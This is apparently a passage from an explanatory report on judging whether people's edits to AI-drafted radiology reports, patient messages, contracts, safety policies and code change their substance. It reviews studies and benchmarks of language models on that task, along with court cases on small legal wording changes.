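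Sun and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-plus on a test set of 153 real edits. Each model received the preliminary report and one suggested edit, but not the final report. It also received the scan, either as 10, 20 or 50 images or as a video of all its images. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Label | Most common answer | Accuracy of always giving it | Accuracy of the models |
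|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Addition | 110 of 153 (0.72) | 0.79–0.87 |
| Severity | Negligible | 117 of 153 (0.76) | 0.41–0.65 |
| Support from the scan | Agree | 132 of 153 (0.86) | 0.42–0.80 |

The models were good at naming the type of an edit, which they can often infer from the wording. On severity, the best model scored 0.647, below the 0.76 it would have scored by labeling every edit negligible. Showing the models more images didn't reliably help.

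Still, calling everything negligible would miss every serious problem. A score of 0.647 means 99 correct answers out of 153, and two very different models could both achieve it:

| | Negligible edits right | Moderate and critical edits right | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 63 of 117 | 36 of 36 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Careless model | 99 of 117 | 0 of 36 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
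| Always "negligible" | 117 of 117 | 0 of 36 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The last column averages recall across the three severity levels, so each level counts equally. The cautious model raises many false alarms but finds every serious edit, and only this column shows it is the best of the three. Sun and colleagues report accuracy but not recall for each level, so we can't tell from their results which of these three the real models resemble.

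The paper also reports a composite score, which counts an answer as correct only if all three labels are correct. The best model scored 0.399 on the real edits. Always answering "agree, negligible, addition" would score at least 0.346, which is the score if these three most common labels overlapped as little as possible.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of edits. To test whether models could spot bad suggestions, the researchers added 121 false edits written by GPT-5.2, which a radiologist confirmed were wrong. The best severity score fell to 0.56 on this larger set, but only 51% of the edits were now negligible, so the models narrowly beat a constant answer of "negligible".

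RADAR is too small to show reliably how well models find the most serious edits. Only nine of its 153 real edits were critical, so even a model that caught all nine could have a true recall of about 70%. It also excludes edits that refer to earlier scans, since nobody can verify them from a single scan. Some of those may be among the most important in practice, such as a note that a lump has grown since last year.

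### Where radiologists disagree

RADAR relied on one radiologist's severity labels, but radiologists often disagree about whether a difference between two reports matters. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, 2025) asked four senior radiologists and four residents to compare 100 pairs of breast imaging reports. Each pair consisted of a resident's draft and a senior radiologist's final version. GPT-4o did the same task.

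The readers agreed fairly well on whether an important finding was missing or added (Krippendorff's alpha 0.77), but less on whether the resident had used the right technical terms (0.60). GPT-4o also matched the majority of the senior radiologists more often on findings (90.5%) than on terms (78.3%). Replacing any one reader with GPT-4o changed the group's alpha by 0.013 or less on average.

Most of the disputes over terms were about whether a change was clinically significant or only stylistic. Some of the hospital's senior radiologists give the size and position of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts". Verdone and colleagues consider the significance of an edit from one wording to the other subjective if the diagnosis category and the recommendation stay the same. The hospital has to decide whether to count these edits, because more training for the classifier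 can't settle the question.

The study's agreement figures don't apply to very short edits. Verdone and colleagues left out pairs with an edit distance of 50 characters or less, to avoid nearly identical reports. That also removed any pair in which the senior radiologist only changed "left" to "right" or deleted the word "no".

### Style effects on radiology metrics

Researchers often score AI-written radiology reports automatically by comparing them with a radiologist's report. Jeong and colleagues show that if a hospital used the same metrics to compare drafts with final versions, a low score would not reliably indicate a material edit. They had a language model rewrite radiologists' chest X-ray reports in 12 ways, for example as a structured list or with the normal findings condensed. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found a difference that could change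 clinical decisions in only six.

The metrics' scores changed much more. In one example, an AI-written report scored 0.833 on a metric called GREEN, but 0 when the radiologist's report it was compared with summarised the normal findings instead of listing them. If a clinician shortened a draft in this way, GREEN could make a surface edit look like a serious correction.

The rewording changed which AI system appeared better. On the RadCliQ-v1 metric, the model Libra beat CheXOne when the researchers used the original reports from one collection. With the rewritten reports, CheXOne won in six of the 12 versions and tied in four.

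The most stable metric, CRIMSON, ignores normal findings by design, which avoids many false alarms. But some clinicians in the Irvine interviews said they often add "pertinent negatives", such as a symptom the patient denied, because these show what the doctor considered and ruled out. CRIMSON could miss the equivalent edits in radiology reports.

The rewritten reports are useful for testing classifiers. The researchers have released 120 of the pairs with the radiologists' ratings, and a developer could use the pairs rated equivalent as examples of harmless paraphrases.

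### Messages to patients

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work such drafts would leave for the clinician. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it. For each sentence of the clinician's reply, a fine-tuned language model looked for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match count as expected additions, and whatever remains unmatched in the draft counts as expected deletions:

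> precision = matched content / (matched content + expected deletions)
>
> recall = matched content / (matched content + expected additions)

If a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and one sentence matches, precision is 1/10, recall is 1/4, and F1 is 0.14.

The real results were similar. On 300 patient messages, three small models without special instructions averaged 0.07 precision and 0.26 recall. Taken literally, these scores mean a clinician would delete 93% of the draft and write 74% of the reply from scratch.

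This probably overstates how much doctors would edit the drafts, because nobody edited them. Two doctors can write different but equally good replies, and a doctor editing a draft may keep an acceptable sentence they would never have written. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes data from Stanford that is better suited to measuring real edits, because each of its 146,681 sets contains a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's edited reply.

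Seegmiller and colleagues therefore also compared the texts by theme. With 13 doctors and nurses, they defined eight themes, including empathy, questions about symptoms, medical assessment and contingency planning (what to do if things get worse). A second model assigned themes to each sentence, with an F1 of 0.82 against expert labels. On the same 300 messages, the drafts' F1 was 0.58 by theme but only 0.10 by content. So the drafts often covered the same themes as the clinician's reply without giving the same information.

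Themes give a rough idea of which differences could be material. Leaving out an instruction to call if symptoms get worse is more likely to harm a patient than leaving out "I'm sorry to hear that." The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might call for some changes in diet, but the doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

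Two sentences can share a theme and still contradict each other. "Your iron levels look normal" and "Your iron levels are low" are both medical assessments, so the theme score would count them as a match. A classifier could use themes to decide which edits to examine first, but it would still have to compare the claims themselves.

Neither score measures the clinician's effort directly. The formula gives additions and deletions equal weight, although a clinician can delete a paragraph in a moment but needs medical judgment to think of the pregnancy question. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30% of the content. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

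Editing effort also does not always reflect correctness. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They expected to edit drafts from two models run by their own institution less than drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The institution's drafts were better mainly in completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness.

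## Legal and policy text

In a contract, statute or policy, an edit is material if it changes who must do what, when they must do it, or what happens if they don't. A lawyer who changes "shall" to "may" removes a duty as soon as the parties sign, even if nobody reads the clause again. By contrast, a clinician who adds "likely" to a diagnosis changes what the next reader believes, and that reader may or may not act on it.

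Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies revise their published safety policies, breaks this idea into six dimensions. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of them. Here they are applied to an imaginary contract with a software supplier:

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation strength | The supplier will fix faults | The supplier aims to fix faults |
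| Actor | An outside firm audits the system | The supplier audits the system |
| Scope | The supplier encrypts all customer data | The supplier encrypts payment data |
| Threshold or trigger | The supplier reports outages longer than one hour | The supplier reports outages longer than four hours |
| Disclosure scope | The customer receives the full audit report | The customer receives a summary of the audit report |
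| Consequence | After a second breach, the customer may end the contract | After a second breach, the supplier pays a penalty |

Reordering, typo corrections and rewording that keeps the same force are not material changes. Zhu considered checking only obligation strength, which would have been simpler, but most of the material changes in the policies concerned scope, actor or consequence. A program that checks only for "shall" and "may" would miss those.

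### Small edits to a clause

Zhu ranks verbs by strength of obligation on four levels: "must" or "will" at the top, then "intend to" or "aim to", then "may" or "could", and finally "recommend" or "encourage". A plain description of practice, such as "we test every model", counts as top-level, so changing it to "we will test every model" is a surface edit. One real revision changed a commitment about a safety case from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary", a drop of two levels.

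An edit can also weaken a duty while keeping the word "shall". *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can find defects in contracts, gives the example of a supplier who "shall deliver" goods to a specification. In the altered contract, the supplier "shall make every effort to deliver" them. A supplier who tries hard and fails has broken the original contract but not the altered one.

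Zhu classifies the deletion of a list item by the phrase that introduces the list. Suppose a contractor must inspect "all safety equipment, including alarms, extinguishers and fire doors", and a lawyer deletes "fire doors". Zhu treats the deletion as material, because even an incomplete list guarantees that the items it names are covered. Lawyers usually read "including" as introducing an incomplete list, so one could argue that fire doors are still covered, but the contractor could now argue that a fire door is part of the building and not equipment. If "such as" or "for example" introduces the list, Zhu treats the items as illustrations and the deletion of one as a surface edit.

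This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it will sometimes be wrong. Deleting "including the oven" from "all kitchen appliances, including the oven" probably changes nobody's duties, since an oven is a kitchen appliance. People who draft quickly may also use "including" and "such as" interchangeably, and so may AI systems.

A changed definition can alter clauses that the editor never touched. In another example from Roy Choudhury and colleagues, one section of a contract defines a client as any party who buys the company's services, and another defines it as a party with an active contract for at least six months. If a lawyer replaced the broad definition with the narrow one, a clause elsewhere that requires the company to keep every client's data confidential would no longer cover a customer who signed last month. A program could catch this by replacing each defined term with its definition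 before comparing the clauses, so that the change appears in every clause that uses the term.

Changing a cross-reference can have a similar effect. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of language models on Thai law, describes a provision of the Bankruptcy Act that protected people who had bought property in good faith before the bankruptcy petition. The 1941 text protected them against "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment replaced that phrase with "Section 115", which removed the protection against section 114, under which a court had cancelled one buyer's purchase. Zhu's rules treat updated cross-references as immaterial. That is correct when only the numbering has changed, but a classifier can confirm this only by looking up the provisions that the old and new references point to.

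### One comma

Faigley and Witte classed punctuation changes as surface changes, but this can be wrong for legal text. The best-known example is *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit.

Maine's overtime law requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week. It exempts certain work with food, in a list that ends with "storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" produce, meat, fish and perishable foods. A dairy's delivery drivers claimed overtime. The dairy replied that "distribution" was a separate exempt activity and that the drivers were distributing perishable food. The drivers read "packing for shipment or distribution" as covering only packing, for either purpose, which they did not do.

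The list never had a comma after "shipment", so no edit had removed it. The First Circuit stated that with the comma, the exemption would clearly have covered the drivers. Without it, the judges found good arguments on both sides. For example, the only "or" in the list stands before "distribution", which suggests that "distribution" is the last item, but every activity that is certainly exempt is named with an "-ing" word, and "distribution" isn't. The court concluded that the text was ambiguous. Maine law requires courts to read ambiguous wage laws in line with their purpose of protecting workers, so the drivers won.

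If an AI system had drafted this list and a lawyer had added the comma, that edit would have decided whether the drivers could claim overtime. To label the edit correctly, a classifier would have to notice that the draft had two readings and know which one Maine's courts prefer when in doubt. Experts might still disagree with the label. The lower court had held that the exemption plainly covered distribution even without the comma, and on that view adding it would not have changed the substance.

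### A revision meant to change nothing

Texas has been reorganising its statutes since the 1960s to make them easier to find and read. The drafting agency must not alter the statutes' meaning. When the legislature enacted part of the new Tax Code in 1981, it declared that "no substantive change in the law is intended".

Under the old law, a person could claim a refund of sales tax if they had paid it "directly to the state". The new code dropped those words and let "the person who paid the tax" claim. Fleming Foods, a wholesale grocer, had paid sales tax to its suppliers, who passed it on to the state. It later asked the state to refund tax on packing materials that it argued were exempt. The state's tax authority refused some of the claims because, under the old rule, Fleming could claim only through its suppliers, and it had acquired their rights too late.

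An appeals court agreed with the tax authority. It accepted that the new words favoured Fleming but gave more weight to the declaration that nothing had changed. In *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision and enforced the new wording. Its main reason was that people must be able to rely on the current law without searching repealed statutes for differences. It allowed exceptions for obvious slips, such as typographical errors, and for absurd results.

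There was little doubt about what the legislators intended. Ten of them had asked the court to apply the old law, and the Texas House's *Review of Identified Appellate Court Decisions* later listed the ruling among those that clearly failed to carry out the legislature's purposes. But according to the Texas House Judiciary & Civil Jurisprudence Committee's 2009 *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 4126*, state agencies and other courts had followed the ruling since it was issued.

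Not every deletion in such a revision changes the meaning. The Texas Supreme Court contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which it had held that "six months preceding" meant the same as the original "six months immediately preceding".

Developers of a classifier should therefore be careful with editors' descriptions of their edits. If a lawyer returns a contract with the comment "minor clean-up only", the comment is good evidence of what the lawyer intended but weak evidence of what the edits do. A classifier trained with such comments as labels would learn to label the Texas deletion a surface edit.

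### Does the answer change?

One way to test for legal effect is to ask whether the old and new texts give different answers to a practical question. In a similar test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 openly available models questions from Thai court decisions, along with either the statute as it stood on the day of the decision or the current version. Three other language models graded the answers on the Thai bar examiners' scale from 0 to 10.

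In 428 of the cases, an amendment since the decision had changed the relevant rule, and reading the current text lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another 331, the amendment had changed only the wording, and reading the current text did not lower scores. The size of the textual change was only weakly related to the drop in score. The difference between the two groups is partly guaranteed, because in the published examples the label depends on whether both texts give the same answer. Still, it suggests that sorting amendments this way can produce labels that predict a practical effect.

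The labels hold only for the question asked, though. One of the wording-only examples concerns the division of property after a divorce. The 1976 text divides it equally between "the man and the woman", and the 2025 text divides it equally between the spouses. The case is a couple's 2014 dispute over two plots of land, and the answer is the same under both texts. But the amendment could affect whether the rule applies to two married women.

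### Sorting 710 commitments

Zhu's study is one of the most detailed public examples of a language model sorting legal or policy changes by materiality, though it compares successive versions of published policies and doesn't test corrections of AI drafts. The policies are safety frameworks, in which AI developers commit to testing their models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. California law requires large developers to publish and justify any "material modification" to these frameworks but doesn't define the term.

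The coding went as follows:

1. A Claude model compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. It traced each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one and looked for new commitments, which produced 710 rows.
2. For each row, it copied the wording from both versions and labelled the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or added. It also gave a reason and a confidence level.
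3. Zhu verified all the quotations, reviewed 244 rows individually, and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one change.
4. The same model repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier labels. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run had disagreed with the existing codes.
5. Fresh runs of the model coded those 249 rows again, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

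A model can quote both versions perfectly and still misjudge the difference. The evidence on the labels themselves comes from comparing one set of codes with another:

| Comparison | Rows | Alpha for materiality |
|---|---|---|
| The three repeated runs with each other | 710 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Two other Claude models with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Fresh runs with the re-examined codes, disputed rows only | 249 | 0.43 |

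The 0.43 makes the agreement look worse than it was. The two sets of codes matched on 93% of the disputed rows, but about 93% of these rows were material, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 87%. Many of the rows were also disputed for reasons other than materiality. The estimate is imprecise because so few rows were immaterial, and its 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.64.

The high figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhu was the only human coder and the other coders were Claude models following rules Zhu had written. A contract lawyer might disagree about which corrections changed the substance, and nobody has tested that. Zhu acknowledges this and has released a sample with instructions so that people can code it independently.

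### Counting by section

The study's main aim was to find out how many material changes readers could learn about from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For 252 of 392 material changes (64%), the account didn't identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. It contained no hint of 118 of these changes, and for the other 134 it mentioned only the commitment or the general kind of commitment.

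When Zhu grouped the same 392 changes by section instead of counting each commitment, there were 170 units, and the unannounced share fell from 64% to 49%. It fell because a section counted as announced if the account identified any change in it. For example, if a section had five material changes and the account identified one, the whole section counted as announced, even though 80% of its changes were not. Under a stricter rule, which counted a section as unannounced if most of its changes were, the share was 58%.

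A law firm that measures a classifier's recall by section would get a similarly inflated result. A section with five material edits would count as a success if the classifier found only one, even though the partner who signs the contract would not know about the other four.

The accounts were also less complete about changes that weakened the commitments. Among the changes that had an account, 70% of weakened, removed or relocated commitments went unannounced under the stricter reading, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months. It described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. Still, a company that receives a revised contract with a summary of the changes has a good reason to compare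 the versions itself.

### From policies to corrected drafts

The ranking of verbs, the rule for lists and most of the six dimensions should apply to contracts with little change. The edits should also be easier to find, because a lawyer who corrects an AI draft usually leaves most of it in place, while Zhu's coders had to trace commitments through documents that had sometimes been largely rewritten.

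Other parts of the method would also need to change to handle contracts. The coding rules exclude definitions and the duties of anyone other than the developer, but in a contract both sides have duties, and a changed definition can be the most important edit. None of the dimensions obviously covers a change of price or governing law. The label "weakened" is also ambiguous when there are two parties. Extending a payment deadline from 30 to 60 days weakens the buyer's duty and leaves the seller worse off.

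About two thirds of the 710 rows were material, partly because companies had rewritten whole policies. One smaller revision in the study looks more like a corrected draft. Anthropic published it with a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Of the 61 commitments Zhu traced, five had changed materially. The redline marked 15 passages but did not distinguish the six editorial ones from the nine that together made up the five material changes.

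### Planted defects

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested whether models can find harmful changes in contracts when nobody points them out. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's language model, to plant defects in real American contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered files. Some defects conflicted with another part of the contract and others with the law. The simplest task was a yes-or-no question about whether a document contained any discrepancy.

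The table shows results for one of the ten kinds of defect, vague wording that conflicts with a law, in contracts from the CUAD collection. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about half the documents contained a defect.

| Model | Accuracy | Defective documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 48% | about 82% |
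| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% | 77% | about 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 92% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 69% | about 88% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the defective documents by answering yes almost every time. The paper ranks it first because it had the highest F1, 64%, but a program that always answered yes would have scored about 66%.

Three of the four models flagged clean documents more often than defective ones. Random guessing would flag both about equally often, and reversing all of GPT-4o-mini's answers would have raised its accuracy to 67%, so something in the set-up may have misled the models. For instance, the "clean" contracts are real and may contain genuine discrepancies that the scoring counts as false alarms.

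It is also unclear whether this was a comparison task. According to the paper, the models received both the original and the altered documents. But the prompt asks about discrepancies in "the document", and the correct answer was "no" in half the cases, both of which would fit a test that showed the models one document at a time. A materiality classifier has the easier job of comparing two texts side by side, so these results may understate what the same models could do with a redline. The quality checks also leave some doubt, because although one legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, the three people who checked a quarter of the planted defects were language-technology researchers, not lawyers.

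All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but a newer test suggests that reviewing contracts is still difficult. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a language model for Japanese law and tests it on clauses from model contracts, using checklists based on commentary by a lawyer-supervised drafting committee. Anthropic's Opus covered 47.5% of the checklist points, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. The paper's own model covered 24%, although it met 83% of the requirements when writing a contract from a list of terms. It did worst on clauses tilted against the client, the ones a lawyer would most want to correct. These models, too, had to find problems in a single text, without a second version to compare it with.

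### Lawyers' own corrections

No public study seems to have collected lawyers' corrections of AI-drafted contracts and labelled which were material. Confidentiality is probably a large part of the reason. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested software that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's internal rules, using 475 decisions that the company's legal and business staff had made or verified. The decisions covered only five contracts, and the contracts and rules are confidential.

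Some evidence comes from related tools. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes using entailment to compare negotiated contracts with a standard template, a test that works poorly on duties and permissions. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that assesses proposed revisions to clauses, which is closer to judging redlines. The system performed poorly on fine-grained changes such as a larger budget or a different milestone date, which can be the most expensive edits in the contract. A simple program could list every changed number and date for a lawyer to check, without judging which ones matter.

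Government rules are a better source of public data, because US agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then publish the final version. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected ten years of proposed and final rules from 44 agencies. A language model split each rule into provisions, such as a single duty, permission or exception, and matched the proposed provisions with the final ones. It found 80,246 unchanged provisions and 12,466 modified ones. It then sorted the modifications into 14 kinds, including changes to scope, exceptions, deadlines and enforcement, as well as purely cosmetic changes.

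Splitting the text by duty suits legal materiality better than splitting it by sentence, since one sentence can contain a duty and two exceptions. But the matching may hide some of the most important changes. The program found no counterpart in the final rules for another 70,279 proposed provisions, and it counted 71,857 final ones as new. Some of these could be missed pairs that state the same duty in very different words.

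People checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the process and found 95% correct overall. That is encouraging for the process as a whole, but 50 labels spread over 14 kinds of change would average fewer than four per kind, too few to tell whether the model can reliably recognise, for example, a new exception.

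## Code

Edits to code are easier to judge automatically than edits to notes or contracts because code can be run. If a programmer edits a function that an AI system drafted, a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. No such test exists for a discharge letter, because its effects depend on what the reader does.

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Equivalence in code corresponds to two-way entailment in prose. An edit that preserves equivalence, such as renaming a variable, is usually a surface edit.

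No procedure can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. Suppose one could, and take any program P that needs no input. Program A runs P, discards the result and prints 1. Program B just prints 1. A and B are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops, because otherwise A never reaches its last line. The procedure could therefore be used to decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Methods that work for many edits, or that sometimes answer "unknown", are still possible.

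### Three edits to one line

Suppose an AI system drafts a line of prescribing software that decides whether a patient gets the children's dose:

> `return age < 12`

The hospital's existing tests check patients aged 8 and 30. The table shows how four methods would judge three possible edits to the condition.

| Method | `12 > age` | `age <= 12` | `age <= 11` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare syntax trees | Different | Different | Different |
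| Run the existing tests | Same | Same | Same |
| Run both versions on every whole age from 0 to 120 | Same | Different at 12 | Same |
| Check symbolically, with fractions allowed | Same | Different at 12 | Different at 11.5 |

The first edit doesn't change what the code does. The second gives every 12-year-old the children's dose, yet passes the existing tests. The third gives the adult dose to a child recorded as 11.5 years old, but has no effect if the hospital's software stores ages only in whole years.

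A syntax tree represents a program's structure without its spacing and, usually, its comments. Comparing the trees from before and after a correction quickly rules out edits that only reformat the code. But it flags every other edit, including harmless ones such as changing `age < 12` to `12 > age`.

Existing tests show only that two versions agree on the inputs the tests cover. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) used short Python programs that came with tests, but eight of the programs needed an extra handwritten test to catch changes that affect only unusual inputs.

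Differential testing runs both versions on many inputs and reports any on which their results differ, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. It can try every age in whole years, but most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all. If the condition concerned a price of up to $10,000, in cents, a thousand random prices would have only about a 0.1% chance of including the one on the boundary. Choosing inputs close to the numbers in the edited line works better.

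A symbolic checker treats the age as an unknown and searches for a value that makes the two versions disagree. If it can prove that no such value exists, the versions are equivalent for all ages. Proving equivalence is much harder for longer programs. In *EQBENCH*, Badihi, Li and Rubin (2021) pointed out that researchers had mostly evaluated such tools on small programs without difficult features such as loops, text and decimal arithmetic.

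A language model can judge the edit without running the code, and can use a comment elsewhere in the code that ages are whole numbers. Its judgment isn't guaranteed to be right, so its accuracy has to be measured with tests.

### Finding the edit that changed the behaviour

Saghatchian and colleagues built their test from 418 short Python programs. They applied one to five automatic changes to each program, chosen from nine types. Five types preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable or inserting code that never runs. The other four alter it, for example by swapping plus with minus, or "and" with "or". Each non-equivalent pair contains exactly one change that alters behaviour and up to four that preserve it.

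This produced 67,658 pairs of programs, of which the researchers used 4,500, half of them equivalent. They asked five models to judge whether the programs in a pair were equivalent, to name the type of change that altered the behaviour, and to list all the changes in a valid order.

| Model | Equivalent or not | Responsible change | Full list of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% | 26.82% |
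| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16% | 97.07% | 39.27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71% | 54.44% | 25.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93% | 22.67% | 3.09% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% | 19.96% |

The second task most closely resembles judging materiality when a programmer makes several edits at once. Mistral-Small-24B could usually tell that something had changed but often identified the wrong edit as the cause. It named the right one in 94% of cases with a single edit, but in about 35% of cases with five. A reviewer using it would know that a revision was material but might then inspect a harmless edit, such as a renamed variable, instead of the one responsible.

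GPT-4.1-nano labeled nearly every pair non-equivalent. It correctly classified 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones. Removing a worked example whose answer was "no" from the prompt raised accuracy on equivalent pairs only to 31.16%. In a company where most edits are harmless, this model would flag almost all of them.

Without a worked example, asking Qwen3-235B to reason before answering raised its score from 88.02% to 99.60% on equivalence and from 43.51% to 93.51% on identifying the responsible change.

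If the code runs, a developer may be able to find the edit that changed its behaviour without using a model. They can undo one edit at a time, rerun the program and check whether the draft's behaviour returns. This fails when edits depend on each other. For example, undoing only half of a renaming breaks the program.

### Small breaks and large rewrites

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test, CETBench, built from solutions to programming contests. It uses seven types of change, each with a harmless and a harmful form. In one type, both forms reverse an "if" condition, but only the harmless form also swaps the two branches.

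The most relevant pairs for human edits start as two identical programs. After harmful changes, GPT-4o classified 81.0% of these pairs as different, the newer GPT-5.1 93.0%, and the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only 30.5%. After harmless changes, GPT-5.1 wrongly classified 9.5% of the pairs as different.

One harmful change, renaming a variable in some places but not others, seems to have made the test easier. Without that change, GPT-4o recognised only 75.5% of the harmful versions.

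GPT-5.1 did much worse on pairs that solved the same problem with different code, classifying only 50% to 57% of them as equivalent even before any changes. It would therefore be poorly suited to judging a draft that a programmer had rewritten from scratch. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found wrong explanations for right answers. When two programs used different methods and one contained a planted error, a model would often correctly classify the programs as different but attribute this to the choice of method rather than the error.

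In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same bias against large rewrites in 17 older models. Some of their 2,400 program pairs contain code for graphics chips, written in CUDA, that a tool had reorganised to run faster. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the highest overall accuracy (78.0%), correctly judged 90.5% of the non-equivalent CUDA pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones.

o3-mini could also miss a small but serious edit. The researchers deleted one instruction from a CUDA pair that the model had correctly judged equivalent. The instruction makes parts of the program wait for each other, and without it, one part may read data before another has finished writing. The model still judged the programs equivalent, and corrected itself only after a hint about the missing instruction. Differential testing could miss this fault too, because the output may be wrong only when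 the parts run in certain orders.

### Equivalent mutants

Programmers who use mutation testing have long faced the same problem. They make small changes to a program, such as replacing `x == y` with `x != y`, and check whether their tests detect the change in each altered program, or mutant. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test of its behaviour can detect it, and a programmer may waste time trying to write one. Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent range from 4% to 39%.

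*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding equivalent mutants among 3,302 Java and 1,088 C code pairs. Small fine-tuned models did best, with a macro-F1 of 86.58% on Java and 91.57% on C. GPT-4 (2023), prompted without examples, scored 53.61% and 19.41%.

The low score on C reflects the mix of pairs as well as the model. About 83% of the C test pairs were equivalent, and a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 14%. GPT-4 probably answered "different" almost every time.

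The fine-tuned models had almost certainly trained on other mutants of the programs they were tested on, an advantage they would not have on a company's new code. The mutants all came from just 19 Java and 18 C programs, and the researchers divided them at random into training and test sets.

The study also included a simple check that needs no training, which compiles both versions and compares the machine code. Programs with identical machine code are equivalent, but programs with different machine code may be too, because there are many ways to do the same calculation. This method scored at most 50.80% on Java and 10.08% on C, partly because the researchers counted every pair that failed to compile as a mistake.

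### What these tests exclude

Saghatchian and colleagues kept an altering change only if at least one existing test failed afterwards, and Oza and colleagues did the same with harmful changes. This makes the "different" labels reliable, but it excludes edits that the existing tests miss, for which a classifier would be most useful. For example, if the tests covered only ages 8 and 30, neither team could have included the change from `age < 12` to `age <= 12`.

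The "equivalent" labels are less certain. In both collections, they mean that a change was designed to preserve behaviour and the tests still passed, which doesn't prove that the two programs behave the same on every input.

The programs are also short and mostly self-contained. In a real repository, the effect of a line can depend on a file that the edit doesn't touch. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two patches, or sets of edits, were meant to fix how Django prints the last two digits of a year. The first used a function called `format` and kept the last two characters, while the second took the remainder after dividing by 100. With Python's standard `format`, both would turn 476 into 76. But the Django file defines its own `format` function, which needs a date as input, so the first patch crashes.

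Ugare and Chandra let Claude Opus 4.5 search the repository for such details without running its code. On 170 difficult pairs of patches, it was right 78.2% of the time when it reasoned freely and 88.8% of the time when it had to fill in a template tracing what each test would do under both patches. The published percentages imply that, with the template, it still missed 12 of the 70 pairs with different results and wrongly judged 7 of the other 100 to be different.

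On 200 other patches written by an AI agent, the model was right 93% of the time about whether each patch was equivalent to the correct fix. A text similarity score was right 73% of the time, even with the best threshold for those patches. In both experiments, "equivalent" meant only that the two patches passed and failed the same tests, so a changed boundary that no test covered would count as equivalent here too.

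### Differences that the tests miss

Such differences are common in real repositories. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes PatchDiff, a tool that writes tests aimed at the code a patch changed. Among AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fixes on at least one PatchDiff test. Two ordinary test generators, which try to cover as much code as possible, found none of these differences.

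*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that PatchDiff flagged 260 of 877 patches, including 215 that had passed all the developers' available tests. The researchers then checked 77 flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the relevant input.

That uncertainty matters less for classifying human edits. If the draft and the final version give different results on the same input, the edit changed the program's behaviour, whichever version is right. Someone still has to judge whether the input could occur in practice, because a difference that appears only for a patient aged −3 would not affect a hospital.

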